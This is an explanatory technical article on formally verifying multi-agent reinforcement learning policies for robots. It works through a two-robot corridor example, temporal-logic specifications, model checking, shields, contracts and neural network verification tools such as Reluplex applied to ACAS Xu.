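# Verifying multi-agent reinforcement learning from training to physical robots: what the guarantees cover

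## What it means to verify a multi-agent pipeline

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is machine learning in which several decision-makers, or agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent observes part of its surroundings, acts, and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that maps its observations to its actions, to increase its reward. The policy is now usually a neural network. Engineers normally train policies for robots in a simulator, then copy them to the physical robots.

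Verifying a multi-agent system means showing that it meets a precise requirement over a stated range of conditions, including conditions in which nobody has observed it. The evidence may be a mathematical proof, an exhaustive computation or a statistical bound. Each result applies to a specific object, such as a network or a simulator, and may not hold for the next one in the pipeline from training to physical robots.

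Jain, Liu and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers seldom run learned policies on physical multi-robot platforms, and that those who do tend to rely on closed, purpose-built testbeds. Their paper, *JaxRobotarium*, describes a platform that links a simulator and a training library to the Robotarium, a physical testbed that researchers can use remotely.

### Two robots in a corridor

Two delivery robots, A and B, work in a building. Two of its rooms are joined by a corridor wide enough for only one robot. A enters the corridor heading east at the same moment B enters it heading west.

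Chandra, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games*, survey encounters of this kind in doorways, hallways and blind corners. They define a "social mini-game" as a situation in which every preferred path of one robot conflicts with every preferred path of another for some period, so at least one robot must deviate. They attribute the difficulty to symmetry, since both robots have the same abilities, information and incentives, and "A yields" is as good a solution as "B yields". Without something to break the tie, the robots can stop face to face or shuffle back and forth in unison. *Opinion-Driven Decision-Making for Multi-Robot Navigation through Narrow Corridors* (2025) addresses the case with no central coordinator or explicit communication, and describes it as particularly prone to conflict. Learned policies can handle this case. In *Distributed Multi-Robot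 Obstacle Avoidance via Logarithmic Map-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), two physical robots swap places through a narrow corridor without colliding, though the demonstration doesn't show how often the swap would fail.

To keep the arithmetic small, let the corridor be a row of ten cells with an alcove beside cell 5 that holds one robot. A starts in cell 1 and must reach cell 10, and B does the reverse. The standard mathematical description of such a task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as a tuple, which in slightly altered notation is ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩:

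- I is the set of agents, here A and B.
- S is the set of states, with a starting distribution b₀. Each robot can be in eleven places (ten cells and the alcove), which gives 11 × 11 = 121 joint positions.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions of agent i: forward, back, sidestep into or out of the alcove, wait. A joint action **a** contains one action per agent.
- T(s, **a**, s′) = Pr(s′ | s, **a**) is the transition function. In the example a command moves a robot exactly one cell; a more faithful model would let the wheels slip.
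- R(s, **a**) is the reward, which all agents share in the cooperative case. Let it be +10 when both robots have arrived, −100 for a collision and −0.1 for every step.
- Ωᵢ is the set of observations of agent i, and O gives their probabilities. Each robot knows its own cell, and its sensor reports whether another robot stands within two cells ahead. One time in a hundred the sensor misses a robot that is there.
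- H is the horizon, the number of steps in an episode, here 50. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less; authors usually rely on either the horizon or the discount.

A local policy πᵢ maps agent i's history hᵢ of its own actions and observations to its next action or to probabilities over actions. Together, the local policies form the joint policy π. Amato calls centralised training for decentralised execution the most common arrangement. During training, the algorithm may use every agent's information, including the true state, but after deployment each agent has only its own. A verification result for the deployed team must therefore apply to the local policies acting on this limited information.

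Training raises expected reward, which can be the same whether or not a robot risks the collisions a building manager most wants to avoid. With the numbers above, waiting in the alcove for ten extra steps lowers expected reward by one point, and so does pushing through with a 1% chance of a collision. A requirement on collisions therefore has to be stated separately from the reward.

### From specification to fleet

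That statement, the specification, is the first object in the pipeline, and it can be wrong. Suppose it forbids the two robots to occupy the same cell at the same time. If both drive forward at every step, they stand in cells 5 and 6 after four steps and in cells 6 and 5 after five. They have passed through each other, but the specification holds because they never shared a cell. Chandra and colleagues say that robots i and j collide at time t if the sets Cᵢ and Cⱼ, the space their bodies occupy at that time, overlap. In the ten-cell model, this definition would also have to cover the moments between steps. A later guarantee is meaningful only if someone has shown that the specification excludes the events people want excluded. In the same survey, Chandra and colleagues criticize papers on these encounters for often leaving their assumptions and objectives implicit, which makes even their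 test results hard to compare.

The simulator is a program that implements T and O. The one in JaxRobotarium models each robot as a unicycle, a vehicle that can drive and turn but cannot slide sideways. A simulator result carries over to physical robots only if the simulator reproduces every behaviour that matters to the property, or gets its probability right. Jain and colleagues compared their simulator with the testbed's older one in 30 trials of a 10,000-step task and found identical trajectories. This shows that the two programs agree, but it doesn't measure how well either one matches the physical robots.

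Training then runs inside the simulator, and the recorded rewards are averages over sampled episodes. Unless the learning algorithm itself comes with a proof, verification has to start afresh from the trained networks. Training runs with different random seeds produce different networks, and a proof about one does not transfer to another. For their benchmark, Jain and colleagues trained five policies per task and algorithm and averaged the simulated results over all five. They then ran only the best-performing policy on the hardware, so the hardware results do not cover the same set of policies as the simulated averages.

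The trained weights define a fixed mathematical function. Verification can cover the network alone or the closed loop of policies and environment model, in which each action changes what the agents observe next. If the analysis replaces the network with something simpler, it must also bound the difference between the two.

Robots rarely run a policy's weights in the form training produced. JaxRobotarium trains its policies in Jax, a numerical library that the Robotarium does not support, so a deployment module converts the model and cleans up the files before upload. The guarantee still holds after this step if the exported program, with its own rounding, chooses the same actions as the verified network on the same inputs.

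On a robot, that program runs alongside other software. In JaxRobotarium, a policy may output waypoints, which a controller turns into velocities, and an optional layer then alters those velocities to prevent collisions. A theorem about the network alone therefore no longer describes how the robot moves. The network's inputs also change on physical robots. *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes a task in which two robots must give way near a narrow passage. The paper compares using one policy for the whole team with using one policy per robot, and both designs solved the task in simulation. On physical robots, it explains, velocity estimates can be noisy because of control delays and variability in the robot's measurement and motion models. Extending a guarantee to physical robots would require showing that sensing, timing and every added layer satisfy the assumptions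 of the analysis.

The last object is the fleet in operation, with a particular number of machines, worn tyres, pedestrians and software updates. A guarantee applies to it only while the assumed conditions hold in the building, so somebody has to keep checking them. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, states that formal checks give strong assurance only when the criteria, the state estimates and the assumptions about dynamics accurately represent the task. For a corridor team, any of the three can be wrong even when every proof about the team is correct.

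### The form of a guarantee

Most results in this field have the same form: a property P holds with a certain strength over a horizon H, for initial states in a set X₀ or drawn from a distribution D, in a model M that includes the policies. Three strengths of guarantee are common.

The claim "P always holds" covers every run of M from every state in X₀, however unlikely the run. For collisions, it means that s_t is not a collision state for any s₀ in X₀ and any t ≤ H. Since the example's sensor can miss an obstacle, there must be no collision even in a run where the sensor misses every time.

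A claim that P holds with probability at least p allows failure with probability up to 1 − p. An analyst computes the probability of P from the probabilities in the model, so it is only as accurate as they are. If the starting states follow a distribution D, the result is an average over D, which can be high even if some starting states always lead to failure. Suppose D assigns probability 1/200 to a starting arrangement that always ends in a crash, and all other arrangements are safe. The system is then safe with probability 99.5% and meets a 99% requirement, but a fleet that parks in that arrangement every night will crash each time it starts up.

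When engineers can't compute the probability that P holds, they can bound it by sampling and claim that "P holds with probability at least p, at confidence 1 − δ". If 299 independent runs from D produce no collision, they can claim a collision probability of at most 1% at 95% confidence, because a system with a higher collision rate would pass all 299 runs less than 5% of the time (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495). Here p = 0.99 is a lower bound on the probability that the robots avoid a collision, and the 95% is the reliability of the sampling procedure. Running more simulations raises the confidence or tightens the bound, but it doesn't make the robots safer.

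The length of operation a guarantee covers matters as much as its percentage. Robots with a 1% collision risk per passage have a 95% chance of at least one collision in 299 independent passages, and a busy corridor could see that many within days.

Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, divide the field into step-wise and multi-step verification. Step-wise verification examines a single decision and leaves the environment out. Given a network f, a set X of possible inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs, it checks whether any x in X gives f(x) in Y, in which case the property fails. Multi-step verification follows the closed loop of policy and environment over time. They note that a policy can be robust at each step and still become unsafe as errors accumulate.

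The corridor shows how large the difference can be. Under a simple cautious policy, each robot drives forward if its sensor reports a clear path and otherwise waits. This policy is nearly faultless at each step, since it goes wrong only when the sensor misses, one time in a hundred. Over an episode, however, the robots advance to cells 5 and 6 and then wait, facing each other, for the remaining 46 steps. They take 92 sensor readings in that time, and any of them could miss. If the misses are independent, the probability of a collision before step 50 is 1 − 0.99⁹², or about 60%.

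### Properties and verdicts

A safety property requires that something bad does not happen, or happens with at most a stated probability, as in "the robots never collide". A liveness property requires that something good does happen, as in "both robots eventually arrive". A specification normally needs both kinds, because robots that never leave their rooms satisfy the safety property without ever arriving. With a perfect sensor, the cautious policy is likewise safe but never delivers a parcel. Some authors add cooperation properties, which concern relations between agents. For the corridor, these might be "if A enters the alcove, B drives past" or "over many meetings, each robot yields about equally often".

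Temporal logic makes such sentences exact. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, set out the usual basis. A system is a set of states with allowed transitions between them, and a labelling function attaches to each state the elementary propositions that are true there. Linear temporal logic combines these propositions with "and", "or" and "not", and with operators for time. The box □ means "always", the diamond ◊ means "eventually", ○ means "at the next step", and φ U ψ means that φ stays true until ψ becomes true, which must happen at some point. The corridor requirements become:

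- □ ¬collision, for "no collision ever occurs";
- ◊ (A in cell 10 ∧ B in cell 1), for "at some moment both robots are at their goals";
- ¬(B in cell 5) U (A in alcove), for "B stays out of cell 5 until A has reached the alcove".

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) adds a probability bound to such formulas. P≤0.01[◊ collision] means that the probability of ever colliding is at most 1%. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) checks this requirement for a simulated drone team. P≥0.95[◊≤50 arrived] means that both robots arrive within 50 steps with probability at least 95%. The time limit matters in practice because, without it, no finite run can refute the claim that the robots eventually arrive.

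Model checking decides whether a finite model satisfies a formula by exploring all the model's possible executions. If the model doesn't satisfy the formula, the checker usually returns a counterexample, an execution that breaks the property. For the cautious policy and □ ¬collision, one counterexample runs through the positions (4, 7), (5, 6) and (6, 6), and A's sensor misses B at the second position. An engineer can replay it to see what went wrong. Falsification searches for counterexamples without covering every case, which takes less computation. It is good at finding bugs, but a search that finds none doesn't prove that the property holds.

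A verifier is sound if it never declares a property true when the property is false of the object being checked. It is complete if it can settle every question in its range, and so confirms every true property. Complete (exact) verification of common kinds of neural networks is NP-hard even for a single decision, so in practice the worst-case effort grows exponentially with network size. Many tools therefore compute outer bounds on the network's possible outputs, which keeps them sound but means they sometimes return "unknown".

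An abstraction is a simpler model used in place of the original. Merging the ten cells into west (1–3), middle (4–7, with the alcove) and east (8–10) reduces the 121 joint positions to nine. If the merged model still allows everything the original allows, safety in the merged model implies safety in the original. The merged model can raise false alarms, however. For example, robots in cells 4 and 7 are both in the middle region, so the merged model cannot rule out a collision between them.

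An abstraction that leaves behaviour out is more dangerous, because a sound model checker guarantees its result only for the model it checks. If that model replaces the imperfect sensor with a perfect one, the checker will correctly report that the cautious policy never collides, even though the system with the real sensor crashes in about 60% of episodes.

### Why a team is harder than one robot

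The most familiar obstacle is the size of the state space. If each robot can be in eleven places, a team of N robots has 11ᴺ joint positions, which is 121 for two robots, 161,051 for five and about 19.5 million for seven. If each robot's policy also has just eight possible memory values, five robots have about 5.3 billion joint configurations. Physical robots also have continuous positions and speeds.

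Partial observation makes planning harder. According to Amato, finding an optimal plan over a finite horizon takes, in the worst case, polynomial time for one agent that observes the full state, essentially exponential time for one agent with partial observations, and essentially doubly exponential time for a Dec-POMDP. He explains this growth by counting policies. An agent with |Ω| possible observations has (|Ω|ᴴ − 1)/(|Ω| − 1) possible observation histories up to horizon H, and a deterministic policy assigns an action to each. If the corridor sensor had only two readings and the horizon were five steps, each robot would have 31 possible histories. With four actions, that gives 4³¹ policies per robot, about 4.6 × 10¹⁸, and the square of that number for the pair. Checking one given policy is easier than searching for an optimal one, but the check must still account for the histories because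 the policy's behaviour depends on them.

Good policies in such settings need memory. B's sensor can report a clear path both before A comes into range and after A has pulled into the alcove, but B should act differently in the two cases. Policies often store this information in a recurrent network, whose hidden state h summarises the past. Marzari and colleagues therefore ask whether, for a given observation o, there is a hidden state h, reachable through some real interaction history, for which f(h, o) is unsafe. No practical test separates reachable hidden states from unreachable ones, and tools that include too many raise alarms about situations that could never arise.

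Each agent's environment also contains the other agents. The result of A's action depends on both T and B's policy, so any guarantee for A is conditional on B's policy. The guarantee no longer applies once an engineer retrains B, even if A's network is unchanged. For the same reason, checking the robots separately can miss failures that occur only when they act together.

Two 2026 surveys identify multi-agent verification as a main gap. Marzari and colleagues write that the limits of current verification are clearest in two settings, policies with memory and multi-agent systems. They list as an open question when checking each agent separately is enough to guarantee the safety of a team. They compared tools on policies for single-agent control problems such as CartPole and LunarLander, and they report that multi-step verification has no standard benchmarks even for one agent. Manganaris and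 colleagues write that formal methods are "far less explored" for multi-agent policies than for single-agent ones. They see promise in assume-guarantee contracts, which state what each agent will do if the others behave as assumed, but they add that nobody has yet applied these contracts to learned policies at the scale needed for practical robot deployment.

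## Proofs on an abstract model of the task

Engineers can also prove safety before training a network. They build a small model of the task, compute which actions keep that model safe, and let the agents learn using only those actions. Every policy that training can produce stays within the permitted set, so the proof still holds after retraining with a different random seed. But the proof covers only the small model, and someone has to show that the model includes every danger in the building.

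### A patrol in a nuclear plant

*Reinforcement Learning with Quantitative Verification for Assured Multi-Agent Policies* (Riley, Calinescu and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to two simulated robots that patrol six rooms of a nuclear power plant. Together, the robots must visit each room at least three times without running their batteries down, and room 4 is radioactive enough to damage them. The method, assured multi-agent reinforcement learning, has three stages.

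In the first stage, an engineer writes an abstract Markov decision process, a model made of states, actions, transition probabilities and costs. Each room is one place in the model, and a counter for each room records zero, one, two or at least three visits. Two robots have at most 6² × 4⁶ = 147,456 combinations of positions and counts, and a third robot would multiply that by six. The model leaves out time and exact routes. It assigns each move the battery use of the longest likely path, and each pass through room 4 a risk that depends on exposure. Entering and leaving through Hallway A takes 30 seconds and carries a risk of 0.03. Using Hallway D both ways takes 46 seconds and carries a risk of 0.07, while entering through one hallway and leaving through the other takes 34 seconds and carries a risk of 0.04.

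In the second stage PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems, searches for an abstract policy that meets three PCTL requirements:

- P≥0.80[◊ finished]: the team completes all its visits with probability at least 80%.
- R≥0.35[◊ finished]: the batteries do not fall below 35%.
- R≤0.20[◊ finished]: the accumulated risk of damage is at most 0.20.

The operator R bounds the expected total of a quantity that accumulates over a run. If several policies meet the requirements, the user chooses between them. If none does, the engineer has to revise the model or the requirements.

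The paper gives these limits but not the values PRISM computed for the chosen policy. Three passes through Hallway A add up to a risk of 0.09, and three through Hallway D add up to 0.21. If the robots make exactly three passes, the risk limit excludes only the plan that uses Hallway D every time. Adding the risks is cautious, since the probability of at least one damaging pass can't exceed the sum. In the published fragment of the model, every move succeeds with probability 1, so a fixed plan finishes either always or never, and the 80% requirement excludes only those that never finish.

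In the third stage, the robots learned in a more detailed robot simulator. They used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each state. The researchers turned PRISM's policy, a list of moves such as "robot 2 goes from room 2 to room 0", into limits on each robot's actions. Each robot had two rooms to itself, and the robots shared the other two.

Riley and colleagues ran 200 learning episodes with the constraints and 200 without. The unconstrained robots needed more than 150 episodes before they completed the patrol consistently, and one of them often emptied its battery on the way. Their final policy reached a risk level of 9, which matches three passes at 0.03, but it violated the battery requirement. The constrained robots took somewhat more risk but never exceeded the limit, and their batteries stayed above the required level from early in training.

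In the doctoral thesis *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Quantitatively Verified Constraints*, Riley (2022) repeated the experiment on larger maps and with other learning algorithms, with five runs each. On a map with eight patrol points and a 10% risk limit, two constrained robots stayed at about 7% risk through all 300 episodes, while unconstrained robots were still breaking the limit late in training. On a second map, with a 20% limit, three algorithms ended at 15%, 11% and 10% risk. In an experiment with neural networks, three agents learned to collect flags in a building watched by cameras. They reached seven of the nine flags while their accumulated risk of detection stayed below the 30% limit.

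The three different results on the second map point to a weakness in the argument. PRISM evaluates one abstract policy, but the learners can repeat the permitted moves or combine them in other orders. The bound carries over to the learners only if every combination the constraint allows satisfies it, and the evidence for that is the risk measured in simulation. The published model for the 10% map also has a problem. It adds 0.1 for each move into or out of the two irradiated points and 0.2 for a move between them, so the six required visits always total at least 1.2. Because this total exceeds 1, it is a score and cannot be a probability, so the 10% limit does not follow from the model checking alone.

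El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León (2021), in *An Abstraction-based Method To Check Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement-learning Behaviors*, used a similar approach for agents that learn with neural networks. They write the safety constraints in PCTL and build an abstract model to reduce the computation needed for verification. They aim for a guarantee that holds during both training and testing. Later work on shields builds on their abstraction.

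### Safety as a game

A shield blocks or replaces unsafe actions. It is computed from a discrete model and, unlike a check of a single plan, the computation covers every action the shield permits in every state the team can reach.

The computation treats safety as a game between the team and its environment. In each round, the team picks a joint action, and the environment then picks any next state with nonzero probability in the model. The team wins if it avoids the bad states forever. The size of a nonzero probability makes no difference, so a wheel slip that happens once in a million moves counts as much as one that happens on every move.

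To solve the game, a program starts with the set of all states that are not bad. It deletes every state in which no joint action keeps all possible next states inside the set, and repeats this until there are no more states to delete. The remaining states form the winning region W. In each of these states, the shield permits only joint actions whose possible next states all lie in W. The safety proof is by induction. The team starts in W and every permitted joint action keeps it there, so the team never leaves W.

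In the corridor example, suppose the shield knows both positions exactly. The robots occupy different places in 110 of the 121 joint positions, and the program keeps all 110 because both robots can always wait. If the robots needed several cells to stop, the program would also delete positions from which they could not brake in time.

Now suppose A is in the alcove and B is in cell 6. If A steps out while B drives forward, they collide in cell 5. The other three combinations (both wait, only A moves, only B moves) are safe. A central shield receives both robots' positions and intended actions, so it can permit exactly those three. It is the least restrictive design, but every robot has to communicate with it at every step. The computation needed to build a shield also grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) note in *Compositional Shielding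 and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*. With four actions per robot, a team of five has 1,024 joint actions in each of its 161,051 joint positions, or about 165 million combinations to examine. Continuous positions and speeds require a different tool, the safety filter.

### Dividing the shield among the robots

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) credits ElSayed-Aly and colleagues with introducing shields for multi-agent learning in 2021. Researchers have since looked for ways to avoid a single central component.

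One option is to factor the shield into several smaller ones, each responsible for a region or a group of robots. A robot then communicates only with the shield for its current group, though the shields must handle robots that cross between groups. In Adalat and colleagues' "dynamic" version, shields split, merge and are recomputed as the robots move. Smaller shields don't always take less time to compute. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) divides a single agent's model into parts and permits only the actions that every relevant part allows. On one obstacle task, this reduced the size from 37 states to 26 but increased the computing time from one second to two.

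A fully decentralised shield gives each robot its own list of permitted actions, which the robot applies without consulting the others. Any action on A's list can therefore occur at the same time as any action on B's. With A in the alcove and B in cell 6, no pair of lists permits exactly the three safe combinations. If both lists include the robot's move, the robots can crash, so the shield must forbid at least one of the moves.

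How much the team loses depends on how the lists are made. The strictest rule permits an action only if it is safe whatever the other robot does. Under that rule, B may never enter cell 5 while A is in the alcove, because A might step out, so the two robots can never pass each other. Adalat and colleagues use the same two-by-two pattern to show that such lists can exclude the team's best safe action.

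Melcer, Amato and Tripakis proposed a less restrictive method in 2022. As Adalat and colleagues describe it, the method starts from a central shield and one joint action known to be safe. It then adds actions to each agent's list as long as every resulting combination is safe and each agent can still work out the shield's state from its own observations. In the corridor, it could start with both robots waiting and then add "forward" to B's list, which lets B pass. After that, it could not add "step out" to A's list. The robots need no communication while they run, but someone must first compute the central shield. The lists also usually permit less than that shield does.

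Brorholt and colleagues compute a separate shield for each agent, which cut the computation from hours to seconds in two case studies. Safety requirements usually concern the whole team, but each shield guarantees only something local. The method therefore puts the agents in a fixed order, and each agent relies only on guarantees from earlier agents. This suits a line of cars, where each driver depends on the car in front, but it does not cover agents that must rely on each other.

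Adalat and colleagues use contracts, an application of assume-guarantee reasoning, to handle agents that rely on each other. A contract contains one promise per agent, written in a temporal logic restricted to safety properties. For the corridor, A could promise to stay in the alcove until B has passed, and B could promise to stay out of cell 5 until A is in the alcove. A's promise makes it safe to put "forward" on B's list. Neither promise ensures that B ever drives past, since that is a liveness property.

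A program certifies a contract in two steps. It first checks that the promises together imply the safety requirement for the whole team. It then runs the deletion procedure with a stricter test, in which a state survives only if each agent can be given a non-empty list of actions such that every combination of one action from each list keeps all the promises and leads to another surviving state. The contract passes if the starting state survives. Because the procedure checks all the promises together, the agents can depend on each other without making the proof circular. During training, a selection algorithm tries certified contracts between episodes and comes to favour those under which the team earns more reward.

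The experiments covered six simulated tasks, with three random seeds per setting. Five tasks had two learning agents and one had three. In one task, which resembles the corridor, two trains meet on a single track in a 7 × 3 grid and must avoid deadlock. The program certified 337 of the 4,097 candidate contracts it examined for this task. In three other tasks, no ordinary decentralised shield existed for the chosen requirement. In one of these, a warehouse where an unloaded robot must clear the way for a loaded one, the program certified 16 of 1,369 contracts. Where ordinary decentralised shields did exist, agents using contracts earned more reward than agents using those shields, and came close to the result of a shielded learner that controls all agents centrally. Training took about as long as with ordinary shields, not counting the search for contracts.

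The robots do not have to communicate at run time if each can determine its own list from the contract and its own observations. The corridor robots fail this condition. When B's sensor reports a clear path, A may be in the alcove, or the sensor may have missed A in cell 5. B cannot tell whether "forward" is on its list, so the team would need messages or a better sensor for the theorem to apply.

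### From the abstract model to the building

All these proofs establish that every run of the abstract model that obeys the constraint is safe. To transfer this to real robots, let α(s) be the abstract state that stands for the real state s. Two conditions are then sufficient for a shield:

- If action **a** can take the real team from s to s′, the model contains a transition from α(s) to α(s′) under **a**.
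- If the model labels α(s) as safe, then s really is safe.

A requirement with a percentage in it also needs probabilities that are correct or err on the pessimistic side.

Bisimulation is one way to meet both conditions. It merges two states only if they have the same labels and each can match the other's moves. Adalat and colleagues cite El Mqirmi and colleagues for an abstraction of this kind. But a bisimulation compares the abstract model with a more detailed model, so if the detailed model is a simulator that leaves something out, the abstraction leaves it out too.

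A single missing transition violates the first condition. Suppose the corridor floor slopes at cell 6, so a robot waiting there sometimes rolls forward. A shield computed for a level floor allows A to wait in cell 5 while B waits in cell 6, and B can roll into A. If the model had included the slope, the shield would have blocked that pair of actions and made A back away or enter the alcove.

The patrol model has a larger omission, since no state in its published code represents a collision between the two robots. Each transition moves only one robot, so the two never move at the same time. The proof about radiation and batteries therefore does not show that the robots will avoid colliding head-on in a hallway.

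Merging a safe state with an unsafe one breaks the second condition. An engineer might treat cell 5 and the alcove as one place, "the middle", and label it safe for two robots because one can stand in each. That label then covers two robots in cell 5, so a model checker will approve a policy that puts them there.

A wrong probability can be harder to notice. Suppose a patrol plan includes three passes through room 4, each with an assumed 3% chance of damage. If the passes are independent, the chance of any damage is 1 − 0.97³, or 8.7%, well below a 20% limit. If the true chance per pass is 8%, the total is 1 − 0.92³, or 22.1%, which exceeds the limit. An error this large is quite possible if engineers estimated the 3% from 100 test passes with damage in three, because the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.6% to 8.5%. Shields depend only on which transitions are possible, so a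 wrong probability affects them only if the model assigns zero probability to a transition that can occur.

Riley acknowledges that the guarantees fail when the model is wrong, and the thesis includes two repair methods. It tests both in a simulation where two robots search a damaged building for flags after some passages have closed and others have opened. In the first method, an expert corrects the model and reruns PRISM, and the robots keep what they learned in the rooms where the plan has not changed. They first found all six flags after 150 episodes, compared with 450 when they started again from nothing.

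In the second method, the robots handle the correction. When a robot observes something that contradicts the model, the team restricts itself to unaffected areas while PRISM computes a new plan. Learning took more than six times as long as with the first method, and the robots need sensors that can recognise every new risk. Until one of them notices a change in the building, the team continues to follow constraints computed for the building as it was before. According to the thesis, which tested teams of at most three robots, verifying larger models is likely to require a lot of time and computing resources.

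## Proofs about the trained networks

After training, a network's weights are fixed, so a program can analyse them directly. The analysis can find faults in a policy that performed well in every test. It needs no constraints on the agents while they learn, but engineers must repeat it whenever they retrain the network.

### Checking a single decision

The step-wise question is whether any input x in a set X gives an output f(x) in a forbidden set Y. X usually contains infinitely many inputs, so testing them one at a time can't answer the question. Verification programs instead use two main methods, both of which can be shown on a very small network.

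Suppose a robot measures the gap g, in metres, to an obstacle ahead, and a network turns the gap into a speed v, in metres per second. The network has two hidden nodes. Both use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero:

- h₁ = max(0, g)
- h₂ = max(0, g − 1)
- v = h₁ − h₂

The speed equals the gap for gaps up to one metre and is 1 m/s for longer gaps. Let X be all gaps from 0 to 2 metres and Y be all speeds above 1.5 m/s.

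Bound propagation passes a whole interval through the network. If g lies in [0, 2], then h₁ lies in [0, 2] and h₂ lies in [0, 1], so the speed can range from 0 − 1 = −1 to 2 − 0 = 2 under these bounds. The method is sound because [−1, 2] contains every speed the network can produce. But this interval overlaps Y, so the program has to return "unknown". The true range is [0, 1]. The computed interval is too wide because the calculation treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, although a speed of 2 would require the gap to be 2 metres at one node and at most 1 metre at the other.

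The program can then split X and try again, a procedure called branch and bound. For gaps in [0, 1] the speed lies in [0, 1], and for gaps in [1, 1.5] and in [1.5, 2] it lies in [0.5, 1.5]. None of these speed ranges reaches Y, which proves the property. More advanced tools carry linear formulas through the network instead of intervals. For gaps above one metre, they find v = g − (g − 1) = 1 without further splitting.

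Constraint solving instead assumes that a violation exists and searches for it. The solver combines the network's equations with the input range 0 ≤ g ≤ 2 and the violation v > 1.5. A ReLU is either inactive, with output zero, or active, with output equal to its input, and in each case the equations are linear. Here h₁ is active over the whole input range. If h₂ is inactive, then g ≤ 1 and v = g, so v is at most 1. If h₂ is active, then v = 1. Neither case has a solution, so the property holds. A solution would have been a specific input that violates the property.

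A network with n ReLUs can have 2ⁿ such cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reduced the number that a program has to examine. Its solver lets a candidate solution break some ReLU equations temporarily and repairs them one by one. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only after five failed repairs. In the experiments, splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often fixed the state of all the others. Reluplex answered all eight simple queries in a test with a four-hour limit, each within 93 seconds, while the best of five general-purpose solvers answered three.

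Exact verification is still NP-hard because a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to a set of variables makes every clause in a list true, where a typical clause is "p or q or not r". The network takes one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. For each variable x, it outputs x − max(0, 2x − 1), which is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1. It also has one output for each clause. For the example clause, this is 1 − max(0, r − p − q), which equals 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false, provided the inputs are all 0 or 1. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes the network output a zero for every variable and a one for every clause. A verifier that was fast on all networks would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, and no known method does that.

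### What current tools can handle

Marzari and colleagues compared tools for checking whether bounded sensor noise could change a policy's chosen action. Many tools took similar times on a standard aircraft benchmark, but their times differed more on policies trained by reinforcement learning. Bound propagation consistently beat exact solvers as the number of queries increased. The tools α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl scaled well across the benchmarks, which Marzari and colleagues attribute to tight linear bounds and good choices of where to split.

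A yes-or-no answer gives an engineer little help in repairing a policy. Some tools therefore compute the preimage of Y, the set of all inputs in X that lead to a forbidden output. Computing it exactly is harder still, so most tools approximate it. The survey gives the share of the unsafe region that each tool found and the time it took:

| Policy | Exact method | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
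| Vertical aircraft avoidance | 100%, 6,352 s | 90.8%, 12.8 s | 90.5%, 0.65 s | 90.5%, 0.3 s |
| CartPole | – | 75.5%, 32 s | 76.5%, 2 s | 76.8%, 4.5 s |
| LunarLander | – | 75.1%, 85 s | 76.5%, 12 s | 75.6%, 59 s |
| Dubin's rejoin (aircraft formation) | – | 78.7%, 656 s | 85.0%, 260 s | 90.1%, 66 s |

The approximate tools are hundreds or thousands of times faster on the first policy, but they miss between 9% and 25% of the unsafe region across the four policies. Their results are good enough for choosing new training data or deciding where a robot needs a fallback controller, but they don't show that the remaining inputs are safe.

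### Local proofs for an aircraft system

The best-known test case for these methods is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers computed a table of advice that took up more than two gigabytes. As a possible replacement, researchers trained 45 neural networks that together need less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and receives the distance and angle to an intruding aircraft, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" (no turn is needed) and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The choice of network depends on the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude.

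Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties. Two of them rule out advising "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks to which they apply, taking about eight hours for one property and three and a half for the other. Another property limits the score of "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in about 110 hours of computing and timed out on the other four.

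A related property, φ₂, is that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scored advice for a distant, slow intruder. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks. Katz and colleagues explain that this behaviour is acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. A violation can therefore mean that the specification was too strict.

One counterexample also doesn't show how common violations are. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) counted violating inputs and showed that at least 2.35% of the inputs to one ACAS Xu network violate φ₂. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) introduced a method that bounded the share of violating inputs to within a margin below 0.7% in under an hour on each of three networks, while an exact count took at least four hours. Computing time is still a problem even for networks this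 small. In an ACAS Xu comparison in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026), branch and bound timed out on every network tested.

### Following the policy over time

The ACAS Xu properties concern single pieces of advice, not collisions. Whether two aircraft collide also depends on how they move and on the advice that follows. Closed-loop reachability analysis accounts for both by passing a set of states alternately through the policy and the equations of motion.

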